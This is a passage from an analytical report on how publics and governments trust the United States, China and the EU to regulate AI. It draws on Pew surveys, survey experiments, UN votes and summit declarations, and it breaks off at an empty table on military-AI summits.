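The samples are too small to track changes in opinion by comparing people who answered in different weeks. Pew spoke to about 1,000 people in most countries, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. If 150 of them answered in one week, the margin for that week would be about 8 points, enough to hide most real changes. The people who answered in one week may also differ from those who answered in the next, for instance because the interviewers had moved to another part of the country.

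Pew instead used a regression on each country's whole sample to estimate how the probability of a favourable answer changed with the interview date. It controlled for age, gender, education and, where available, political ideology. Without these controls, a run of left-wing respondents late in the survey could have looked like a change of opinion.

Favourability towards the United States still fell significantly in Greece, India, Italy, Kenya, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Thailand. In many countries, people who answered later were also less likely to call the United States a reliable partner. Views did not change significantly in Spain and Germany, where they were already very negative. Pew waited until after Ramadan to start interviewing in most of the Muslim-majority places, by which time any early reaction to the war would have been over. Opinion of the United States rose slightly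 in Pakistan, where Pew began interviewing on 8 April, just before the country hosted peace talks between the United States and Iran.

The regression shows that opinion fell during those weeks, but something other than the war could have lowered it, and people's own finances may explain part of the change. South Korea depends heavily on energy shipped through the Strait of Hormuz, and as energy prices rose, South Koreans became gloomier about their economy as well as about the United States. The analysis also cannot show how much of the fall since 2025 came from the war, because in every country Pew did most or all of its interviews after the strikes had begun. It does suggest that a yearly poll's results partly reflect the news of that spring, which would make favourability too changeable a basis for a government's choice of AI suppliers.

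### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 3,605 Americans that March. It asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "none at all" or "not sure". *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) counts the first two answers as trust. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union and 34 percent distrusted it. The figures were 37 and 48 percent for the United States, and 27 and 60 percent for China.

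Ten countries show how much the pattern varies:

| Country (2025) | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China | Trust their own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 71% | 33% | 23% | 70% |
| Canada | 57% | 33% | 17% | 64% |
| Japan | 43% | 41% | 7% | 41% |
| South Korea | 53% | 58% | 21% | 55% |
| India | 44% | 64% | 27% | 89% |
| Indonesia | 58% | 54% | 64% | 74% |
| Turkey | 36% | 23% | 32% | 60% |
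| South Africa | 42% | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| Nigeria | 72% | 79% | 79% | 46% |
| Mexico | 35% | 24% | 38% | 50% |

The European Union's lead comes largely from European respondents. Ten of the 25 countries are European, and nine of those belong to the Union. Across these ten, median trust is 55 percent for the European Union, 34.5 percent for the United States and 24.5 percent for China. Across the 14 non-European countries other than the United States, the medians are 48.5, 45.5 and 32 percent. The European Union therefore leads the United States by about 20 points in Europe but only 3 points elsewhere. More people trusted the United States than the European Union in India, Israel, South Korea, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. The European Union has an AI law and the United States has no federal equivalent, but this does not seem to have earned the Union much additional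 trust outside Europe.

Trust in the European Union also varies among Europeans. Only 38 percent of Greeks and 42 percent of Italians trusted it on AI. In Germany, 43 percent of people who like the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted it on AI, compared with 78 percent of those who don't like the party.

Respondents were also less certain about the European Union than about the United States or China. In Japan, 43 percent trusted it and 37 percent were not sure. People with more education trusted it more in 19 countries, perhaps because they were more likely to know what it does about AI. Some of the trust was also weak, as in Sweden, where only 9 percent had a lot of trust in the Union and 45 percent had some. For the United States, the Swedish figures were 3 and 22 percent.

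People in most countries trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust any foreign power. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country to do so. Respondents trusted the United States more than their own country in only five places, which were Greece, South Korea, Kenya, Nigeria and Argentina. In India, 64 percent trusted the United States and 89 percent trusted India. The Indian government would probably please more voters by writing its own rules than by adopting American ones, even though Indians have little against the United States as a regulator.

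### Liking a country and trusting it on AI

People who like a country are much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57 percent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Poushter and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in every foreign country they surveyed. There were also gaps for China and the European Union. In Turkey, 55 percent of those who liked China trusted it on AI, compared with 21 percent of those who disliked it. In Poland, the figures for the European Union were 61 and 17 percent.

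National averages show a similar pattern, at least for countries where both 2025 figures are easy to find. About 78 percent of Nigerians, 50 percent of South Africans and 29 percent of Mexicans had a favourable view of the United States that year, and 79, 50 and 24 percent respectively trusted it to regulate AI.

The correlation between disliking the United States and distrusting it on AI does not prove that the dislike causes the distrust, or that the country's falling popularity has increased that distrust. Political ideology, for example, could affect both. In 15 of the surveyed countries, including the United States, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States on AI, by 45 to 21 percent in Spain and 53 to 15 percent in Australia. If people on the right also like the United States more under Trump, as seems likely, liking and trust would be correlated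 even if neither affected the other.

A hypothetical survey shows how large such a false effect can be. In it, 400 of the 500 people on the right like the United States, as do 100 of the 500 people on the left. Half of those on the right and a fifth of those on the left trust the United States on AI, whether or not they like it.

| | On the right | On the left | Share who trust the US on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
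| Like the US | 400 people, 200 trust it | 100 people, 20 trust it | 44% |
| Dislike the US | 100 people, 50 trust it | 400 people, 80 trust it | 26% |

Liking has no effect on anyone here, yet those who like the United States are 18 points likelier to trust it.

Ideology cannot explain the Turkish gap, however. Turkey was an exception, with 30 percent of the left, 29 percent of the centre and only 16 percent of the right trusting the United States on AI. If liking the United States made no difference within these groups, between 16 and 30 percent of the Turks who like it would trust it on AI, but 57 percent did. Turks who gave no ideology could shift the numbers a little, but hardly by that much.

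Enthusiasm for AI is a harder confounder to deal with, because people who are excited about AI tend to have more trust in almost every regulator. In Brazil, 58 percent of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30 percent of those who were more concerned. The gap was similar for trust in China among Mexicans (56 to 32 percent) and trust in the European Union among Greeks (62 to 30 percent). People who think AI will turn out well may expect regulating it to be easy.

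Some of the correlation between liking a country and trusting it on AI could reflect respondents' age. Young adults tend to be less worried about AI. In 10 countries they trusted the United States on AI more than people aged 50 and over did, and in 19 they trusted China more than the older group did. In Spain, 54 percent of adults under 35 trusted China on AI, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over. In the 2026 survey, young people in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru also liked both the United States and China more than older people did.

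Each of these comparisons covers one characteristic at a time. A regression like the one Pew used for the Iran war could control for ideology, enthusiasm and age together, but some of the gap would probably remain. Even then, we could not be sure that liking the United States causes people to trust it to regulate AI. Few people abroad have a considered view of American AI regulation, so many may just be repeating their general opinion of the country. Americans seem to do the same, since the two parties live under the same regulators and disagree mostly about the president. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

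The question of cause affects estimates of how trust has changed since 2025. The Turkish figures imply that about a quarter of Turks liked the United States that year, and in 2026 only 13 percent did. If 57 percent of those who like the United States and 12 percent of the rest still trusted it on AI, overall trust would have fallen from 23 percent to about 18 percent. The drop may have been smaller if Turks who turned against the United States over Iran or Gaza still think better of its technology regulation than its longstanding critics do. Trust could also have fallen further if even people who still like the United States have begun to doubt its regulators.

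### Nigeria and Japan

People can trust both rivals in the contest over AI governance. In Nigeria, 79 percent trusted the United States and the same share trusted China. Of all Nigerians, 47 percent had a lot of trust in the United States and 44 percent had a lot in China. They trusted the European Union almost as much, and all three far more than they trusted Nigeria. Japan comes closer to a pattern of trusting one rival and distrusting the other, with 41 percent trusting the United States and 7 percent trusting China.

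Nigerians seem not to see the United States and China as rivals for their trust. In 2026, 63 percent of them liked the United States and 78 percent liked China, so liking and trust still go together for each power separately. Kenya was similar, with 62 percent trusting the United States and 61 percent trusting China, and most Indonesians also trusted both. Trust in one power therefore need not come at the expense of the other. A public that trusts both leaves its government free to work with both. It would be unlikely to object if the government signed an American declaration and joined a Chinese organisation in the same month, and neither decision would be evidence of distrust.

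The African figures may also mean that many people had no opinion about AI regulation and gave a friendly answer. Pew interviewed Nigerians and Kenyans face to face, and people are often reluctant to sound negative to a stranger. In Kenya, 49 percent of respondents said they had heard nothing about AI before the interviewer described it in a sentence, yet only about 20 percent gave no opinion of the United States as its regulator. Even if everyone without an opinion had never heard of AI, at least 29 percent of all respondents must have rated American regulation of a technology they had just learned about, and they are unlikely to have been judging policy. In Nigeria, 32 percent had heard nothing about AI.

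The Japanese were far better informed, as 53 percent had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in the survey. They were also more hesitant, with 41 percent trusting the United States, 32 percent not trusting it and 27 percent unsure. They look firmly pro-American only when their trust in the United States is compared with their trust in China. That 34-point gap would be a good guide to what the public would accept if Japan had to choose between an American and a Chinese standard. If Japan could write its own standard or work with Europe, it would matter more that the United States was trusted by no more Japanese than Japan itself was, and by slightly fewer than the European Union.

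### What the respondents were not asked

Respondents were not asked about specific policies, such as the voluntary American safety framework, the limits on selling chips, or a treaty or coalition that their country might join. A Canadian who doubted that the United States would regulate AI effectively might still want Canada to adopt an American test for dangerous models because they thought it was a good test. A Nigerian who trusted the United States might object strongly if an American export control stopped a local company from buying chips.

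The phrase "regulate effectively" can also be read in several ways. Some respondents may have thought about whether the United States could control its AI companies, and others about whether it wanted to. Some may have pictured regulation inside the United States, in which few foreigners have much stake, and others rules that their own country would have to follow. The word "effectively" may even have raised China's ratings among people who dislike its government, since someone who disapproves of Chinese officials' orders can still believe that companies will obey them. Trust in a regulator is also different from trust in AI products, which people may use every day whatever they think of the government behind them.

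Pew's question is a reasonable measure of reputation, but the 37 percent who trusted the United States are not necessarily the share who would accept any particular American proposal. A survey could measure acceptance more directly by describing an American rule and asking whether the respondent's country should adopt it, then asking again after stating the drawbacks.

### What changed in 2026

The figures for the 25 countries predate much of the fall in American standing. Pew ran the survey from January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, to that April. In the 20 countries it surveys every year, median favourability towards the United States has since dropped from 48 to 36 percent, while favourability towards China has risen from 38 to 46 percent. Nigeria's high trust in the United States on AI may not have lasted. The share of Nigerian Muslims with a favourable view of the United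 States fell from 73 percent in 2025 to 36 percent in 2026, though 82 percent of Nigerian Christians still viewed it favourably.

Pew asked about AI again in a survey of 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented the survey mainly as a study of fears about jobs and inequality, but it also asked whether people trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), a median of 43 percent in seven middle-income countries trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the European Union. People trusted China the most in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, thought that China's growing popularity in many middle-income countries had probably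 contributed to this trust.

The median for the United States is much lower than in 2025, but the two medians cannot show a trend because they cover different countries. In the nine middle-income countries of the 2025 survey, the median was 50 percent for the United States, 42 for the European Union and 39 for China. That survey included none of the places that The News International named, which include some of the publics most hostile to the United States in the world. In Pakistan 15 percent have a favourable view of it, and in Malaysia 19 percent. The American figure would have been lower in these places even if nobody had changed their mind since 2025.

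The link between liking a power and trusting it on AI held in five new places. In each, China's favourability was at least 30 points higher than that of the United States, and more people trusted China than the United States on AI. The better-liked power had also been the more trusted one in Indonesia and South Africa a year before.

The newest figures on American reliability are somewhat out of date for AI. In Pew's 36-country survey, 59 percent of Japanese and 35 percent of Canadians called the United States a reliable partner. Pew finished the survey on 13 May 2026, and the following month the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, cutting off foreign access.

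## Experiments that vary who proposes a rule or makes a system

The Pew surveys found that people who like the United States are more likely to trust it to regulate AI, but ideology or enthusiasm for AI could explain some of that link. A survey experiment can rule out such explanations by randomly assigning each respondent to read one of several versions of a proposal or product description that differ in only one feature.

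Suppose 2,000 Canadians read about a safety test for AI models. Half read that the United States proposed the test, and half that the European Union did. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the two halves contain about the same number of conservatives, AI enthusiasts and young people. If 45 percent of the first half and 55 percent of the second want Canada to adopt the test, then naming the United States instead of the European Union lowered support by 10 points, give or take about 4 points for chance.

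### An American message to Japan

Agadjanian and Horiuchi (2020), in *Has Trump Damaged the U.S. Image Abroad?*, used this method to test whether foreigners react more to an American messenger or to the message. In April and May 2017 they showed more than 3,000 Japanese adults one of eight versions of a short statement of American policy. The statement came from either Trump or an unnamed congressman, was cooperative or uncooperative, and concerned either security or educational and cultural exchange. In one version, Trump said that Japan should pay entirely for its own protection. Respondents then answered four questions about the United States, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

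In *Since Trump's election, the U.S. image abroad has plummeted*, Horiuchi and Agadjanian (2018) report that the content of a message affected opinion about four times as much as Trump's name did. His name made opinion considerably worse when the message was uncooperative, but had no significant effect when it was cooperative. The topic hardly mattered. They think these results may explain why Japanese favourability, which fell from 72 to 57 percent when Trump took office, recovered by 10 points within a year, after he had pledged close security cooperation.

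The respondents came from an online job platform and were younger, richer and better educated than most Japanese. Japanese opinion of the United States had also been very favorable, so it could fall a long way. An unfriendly message might do less damage where opinion is already very low.

If the result holds for AI, a generous American offer of chips would be received almost as well from Trump as from someone else, but a threat to cut off access would do more harm coming from him. Both messengers were American, so the experiment cannot show whether Japanese participants would have preferred the same message from the EU or China. It also measured their opinions of the United States afterwards, not whether they thought Japan should go along with the policy.

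### What people want from AI rules

A conjoint design varies several features at once. Respondents see two proposals side by side, each a random mix of features, and choose one. Researchers can use thousands of these choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features it appeared with.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied at the national or international level.

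A feature that made no difference would win half the time. Proposals for safety won about 56 percent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The results also differed between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
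|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Leans towards safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Leans towards safety | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

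Lundgren and Tallberg's tests broadly support adding the three effects together. On that basis, respondents would choose international safety rules written by governments about 59 percent of the time, and national rules written by firms to promote innovation about 41 percent of the time. The second combination is close to the American position, which Lundgren and Tallberg call the least consistent with public preferences, even among Americans. But respondents did not reject it outright. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

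None of the features specified which states would lead or take part, so one respondent may have imagined "international" rules as a UN treaty and another as an American-led coalition. The study therefore measures disagreement with the content of American policy rather than distrust of the United States.

### Who leads an international agreement

An earlier conjoint experiment did vary the sponsor. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents compared international AI proposals written under the leadership of the United Nations, the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together. The proposals also varied in how many countries took part (40 to 160 of 195), how strict enforcement would be, and which risks they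 covered.

People across the six countries preferred the United Nations as leader, and they strongly preferred wide participation. Gallego and colleagues do not rank the United States, China and the European Union against one another in their stated findings. The UN's popularity cannot be explained only by people expecting more countries to sign a UN agreement, because each proposal in the conjoint experiment specified the number of countries, and the computer varied that number separately from the leader.

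It is harder to tell whether the result has anything to do with distrust of the United States. A respondent who trusts the United States may still think it fairer for the United Nations to write rules for 160 countries. The survey also took place while Joe Biden was president, before most of the fall in American standing. It tested a kind of global agreement that the US government now refuses to join or lead.

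### Chatbots with a national label

Other experiments vary the supposed origin of an AI system. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether Americans resist arguments from a Chinese chatbot. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot introduced as either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both were really OpenAI's GPT-4o. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. Over three rounds, the chatbot argued against the participant's view.

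Participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. Whether the chatbot was labeled "American" or "Chinese" made no significant difference to this change, and the tests ruled out a difference larger than 0.28 standard deviations. Participants insulted the chatbot or its origin in only 4 of 543 turns with the "American" chatbot and 6 of 666 with the "Chinese" one.

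The label did affect trust. Before the debate, participants rated how competent they expected the chatbot to be, and how honest and caring. They expected the same competence under both labels, but less honesty and goodwill from the "Chinese" chatbot, a small difference of 0.26 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the "American" chatbot would have expected more honesty and goodwill about 57 percent of the time.

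Liu and colleagues found some doubts about a chatbot's honesty and goodwill, which are fairly close to distrust of a state, but these doubts did not change behaviour. However, the participants had nothing at stake and could not switch to another chatbot. Neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones, as a debate about Taiwan or chip exports would have. The researchers also excluded people who later failed to recall the chatbot's name or country, which may have made the groups slightly unequal. This left 222 people with the "Chinese" chatbot and 181 with the "American" one, perhaps because an American label is easier to forget.

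Experiments that ask people to rate or use AI find a larger effect of national origin. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found in four studies that consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI than from a foreign one. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, found that messages presenting technology as a national threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. He also attributed the same model to the respondents' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community, and concluded that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. The respondents were probably Chinese, since his related social media study covers a sanctioned domestic hardware company and a celebrated domestic AI agent.

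These results may reflect loyalty to one's own country more than distrust of another. In parallel, non-experimental surveys, Li (2026, *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*) also found that Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. But most countries have no leading AI company, so a Kenyan ministry, for example, has to choose among foreign suppliers. A preference for domestic systems doesn't help it choose among American, Chinese and European models. None of these experiments used a European label for an AI system, and none asked people outside the United States and China to choose between American and Chinese systems.

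### What a country's name suggests

Even a well-run experiment on national origin can be hard to interpret, because respondents infer several things at once from a country's name. "American" may suggest a very good model, a voluntary rule written to suit business, or a supplier that could cut them off. Suppose the word raises support for a model by 8 points because people expect it to work well, and lowers support by 8 points because they fear losing access. The experiment would find no overall effect, even though distrust had reduced support by 8 points. In the health ministry's calculation, the name changes both V, the extra value of the American model, and p, the probability of a cut-off.

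Asking people directly why they choose a product doesn't solve the problem. In April 2026, YouGov asked people in five European samples to pick up to two things that mattered most when they chose a provider of email, cloud storage or similar services (*European Political Monthly Survey Results*, 2026). Between 4 and 14 percent picked a headquarters in the European Union or an allied country, while 40 to 45 percent picked price. The low figure for headquarters may understate concern about origin, because between 27 and 54 percent picked data security, and some of them may have been thinking about foreign governments. People's stated concerns can also differ from their choices. Respondents in Gallego and colleagues' survey mentioned weapons and job losses most often as worries about AI, yet they gave more support to proposals on data privacy.

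A survey respondent also loses nothing by refusing an American rule, whereas a government that refuses one may lose chips, investment or protection. So an experiment can show that an American label makes a proposal less popular with the public, but the government may still accept it.

### An experiment on American sponsorship

No experiment seems to have tested the United States as the sponsor of an AI rule since its standing fell, so the 2024 survey remains the nearest thing. A new one could ask people to compare proposals for testing AI models, with these features varied at random:

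| Feature | Versions | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | United States, China, European Union, United Nations | The effect of the sponsor's name |
| Independent experts' rating of the test | Excellent, adequate | Beliefs about quality |
| Legal force | Voluntary, binding | Assumptions about what the sponsor wants |
| Sponsor's power to withdraw the testing tools | Can withdraw them, cannot | Fear of a cut-off |

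Suppose the American version does 10 points worse than the European one when the sponsor can withdraw the tools, but only 3 points worse when it cannot. Fear of a cut-off would then explain about 7 of the 10 points. If the gap stayed at 10 points, the cause would more likely be dislike or some other kind of distrust. Researchers should also ask respondents whether their country ought to endorse the test, write it into law or rely on it, because distrust may matter more at the later steps.

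Such an experiment needs a lot of people. When support is near 50 percent, the number of answers needed for each version, n, is roughly

n = 4 / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of finding it. For a difference of 5 points, d is 0.05 and n is 1,600, or 6,400 answers for four sponsors. Finding out whether a gap shrinks by 5 points when the sponsor cannot withdraw the tools takes four times as many answers, about 25,600. If each person judged six proposals, about 4,300 people per country would be enough, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Gallego and colleagues surveyed an average of about 7,500 people in each country.

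Researchers could put the same choices to officials, whose opinions are closer to government policy. In *Dueling Aid Regimes*, Blair, Custer and Roessler ran a conjoint experiment on foreign aid projects and partners with 3,641 policymakers and practitioners from 141 low- and middle-income countries. Few of those countries could build a leading AI model, so their officials will have to decide how much to rely on a foreign one.

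## Summit declarations and United Nations votes, including on military AI

Surveys and experiments mostly measure public opinion. Summit declarations and United Nations votes record the positions of governments, and they cover nearly every country. They are weak evidence of commitment, since a government gives up almost nothing by signing a non-binding text. But they show which governments sided with the United States before its standing fell and which side with it now.

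### Two resolutions in 2024

Under President Biden, the United States could still get an AI text through the UN without opposition. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft as its first resolution on AI, without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The members resolved to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI and to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it. The resolution does not cover military AI. It sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no work on a treaty, according to the legal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024).

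On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, again without a vote. It encouraged states, international organisations and financial institutions to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, so there is no record of which states were for or against them, but the UN lists the co-sponsors of each draft. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) has 123, and the Chinese draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has 143.

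| | US-led text, March 2024 | China-led text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sponsors | 123 | 143 |
| Also sponsored the other text | 104 | 104 |
| Sponsored only this text | 19 | 39 |

About 85 percent of the American resolution's sponsors, including the United States, Britain and Ukraine, also sponsored the Chinese one. China sponsored the American resolution too, but only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). Four African countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were among the first sponsors of both.

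Many of the 19 states that sponsored only the American text had disputes with China. India and the Philippines have territorial disputes with it, Lithuania had fallen out with it over Taiwan, and Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay recognise Taiwan's government instead of Beijing's. Such disputes don't explain the choices of Senegal and Mongolia, which may just not have got round to sponsoring the Chinese text. The 39 states that sponsored only the Chinese text include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, but also Ghana, Panama and Rwanda, which are not enemies of the United States.

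Co-sponsorship did not follow public opinion. Pew found that people viewed the United States much more favorably than China in 2024, yet China's text had more co-sponsors. Canada co-sponsored the Chinese text although only 14 percent of Canadians had a favorable view of China the year before. Because a government may sponsor a text from a country its voters dislike this much, we can't infer much about trust from the number of co-sponsors for either text.

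### From Paris to New Delhi

The United States changed its position before most other states had reason to. In February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris and offered participants a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including China. The first such summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration with 29 signatories, but France had invited many more countries.

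The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, but they should not be counted as a bloc, because the United States wanted a less demanding text and Britain wanted a more demanding one. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

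The 61 signatories should also not be counted as a bloc against the United States. They accepted a declaration written by France, and the United States had proposed no text of its own for them to reject. Even so, some Europeans may well have trusted the United States less after hearing Vance, who told the summit that it would work with partners on its own terms and criticised European digital laws. He left before the next speech, by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

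The United States signed the declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing it, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, along with the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found the American signature noteworthy because the United States had not joined the Paris statement a year earlier.

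The declaration's wording helps to explain why the United States signed this time. The short document uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" things that India had already set up, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI. They also promise to respect national sovereignty. None of this conflicted with the American position. Before the declaration came out, Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The American delegation was more interested in finding customers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said there, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack" (Arindrajit Basu, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, 2026).

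Denmark also signed the declaration. In early 2026, Europeans were worried that the United States might annex Greenland, a Danish territory, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The Danish government had as much reason as any to see the United States as a threat, but it still signed the same declaration, probably because the text required nothing of either country. Distrust does not seem to stop governments from signing harmless texts alongside the United States.

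Argentina, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey are all missing from the list, and their absence doesn't match levels of distrust in the United States either. Most Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI in 2025, but few Turks did. Pakistan's dispute is with India, which hosted the summit.

### The UN scientific panel

The most lopsided recorded vote came in the same month as the New Delhi summit. The General Assembly had created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise research on the technology's opportunities and risks every year. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the members and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's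 *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China. Another 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote, and some may have stayed away to avoid offending anyone.

The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. In the UN's summary, none of the other speakers gave American unreliability as a reason for their position. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), wanted developing countries to have a fair say in AI governance. Spain's delegate argued that no state can build the necessary frameworks alone. Britain's delegate wanted the panel to publish its working procedures so that people would trust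 its reports. Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that there had been a vote.

That silence is weak evidence, because diplomats rarely say in public meetings that a powerful country is untrustworthy. Who supported the panel is better evidence. Cyprus welcomed it on behalf of the European Union and several other states, including Canada, South Korea and Israel. The Israeli public likes the United States far more than the Canadian public does. If distrust of the United States had driven support for the panel, we would expect the Israeli and Canadian governments to have disagreed about it.

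Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, not because of the American objection. Its delegate supported the panel but had serious reservations about the nominee, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Scoring the abstention as half a vote for the United States would therefore misrepresent Ukraine's position.

Most of these governments had also approved the panel earlier. When the Assembly created it in August 2025, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could have objected then, as it did that same morning to a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It demanded a vote on that text and cast the only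 vote against it. Six months later, the United States asked other governments to go back on an agreement it had let through. Kelley found that many governments refused the Bush administration's request about the International Criminal Court because they took their earlier promise seriously, and the vote on the panel looks similar.

The Assembly's other creation, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, with a seat for all 193 members. The American delegation opposed the dialogue in principle but did not boycott it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the United States took part "at the working level", meaning it sent an adviser instead of a minister. The adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Commission's representative wanted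 a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom.

In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. A government with these priorities might be disappointed by the United States even if it trusted the country completely, because the panel and the dialogue are partly meant to give it training and a say in the rules.

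### How governments received China's diplomacy

China has offered these governments what they say they want. Wong and Fedasiuk say it presents itself as a provider of public goods and launched a new initiative on AI governance or capacity-building every year from 2023 to 2025. They argue that its talk of development and inclusiveness is gaining support in developing countries while the United States remains wary of multilateral meetings. They think the Chinese effort can improve China's reputation and spread standards that suit Chinese companies, even if it is mostly performance.

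China and Zambia chair a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which has about eighty countries and UN bodies as members and holds seminars and events. China's delegate asked the new scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, five months before governments ranked it first. Chinese state media treat the 2024 resolution as a triumph, and Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) presents it as evidence of China's pivotal role.

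The number of co-sponsors is poor evidence that countries accepted Chinese leadership, because the United States was one of them. The Biden administration was then restricting China's access to advanced chips, and nobody supposes that it had accepted Chinese leadership. The resolution was non-binding and promised help to poor countries, so refusing to support it would have looked ungenerous. Bloomberg called it "largely symbolic". The same argument applies to the American resolution in March, which China co-sponsored.

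Arindrajit Basu argued in May 2026 that China had not won over the developing world. Governments there use Chinese AI products selectively and attend Chinese seminars, but he thought they had not endorsed China's wider programme and that many also saw value in protecting human rights. He pointed out that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cybersecurity had not persuaded these countries to support state control of the internet. He wrote this two months before WAICO launched, so he could not take its founding members into account.

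No country had to choose between the United States and China in the 2024 votes, because the two had backed each other's resolutions. A vote on a Chinese resolution that the United States openly opposed would test support for China much better. UN diplomacy may not explain China's growing popularity, because Goldsmith and Horiuchi's newspaper counts suggest that few people follow General Assembly resolutions.

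### Military AI

In February 2023, in The Hague, the United States launched a set of non-binding principles that it had drafted for military AI, called the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By October 2024, 54 countries had backed it. These governments held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The declaration could have become one of the best measures of whether falling trust reduces support for the United States, but the United States abandoned it before other governments had to decide whether to keep following its lead.

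The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
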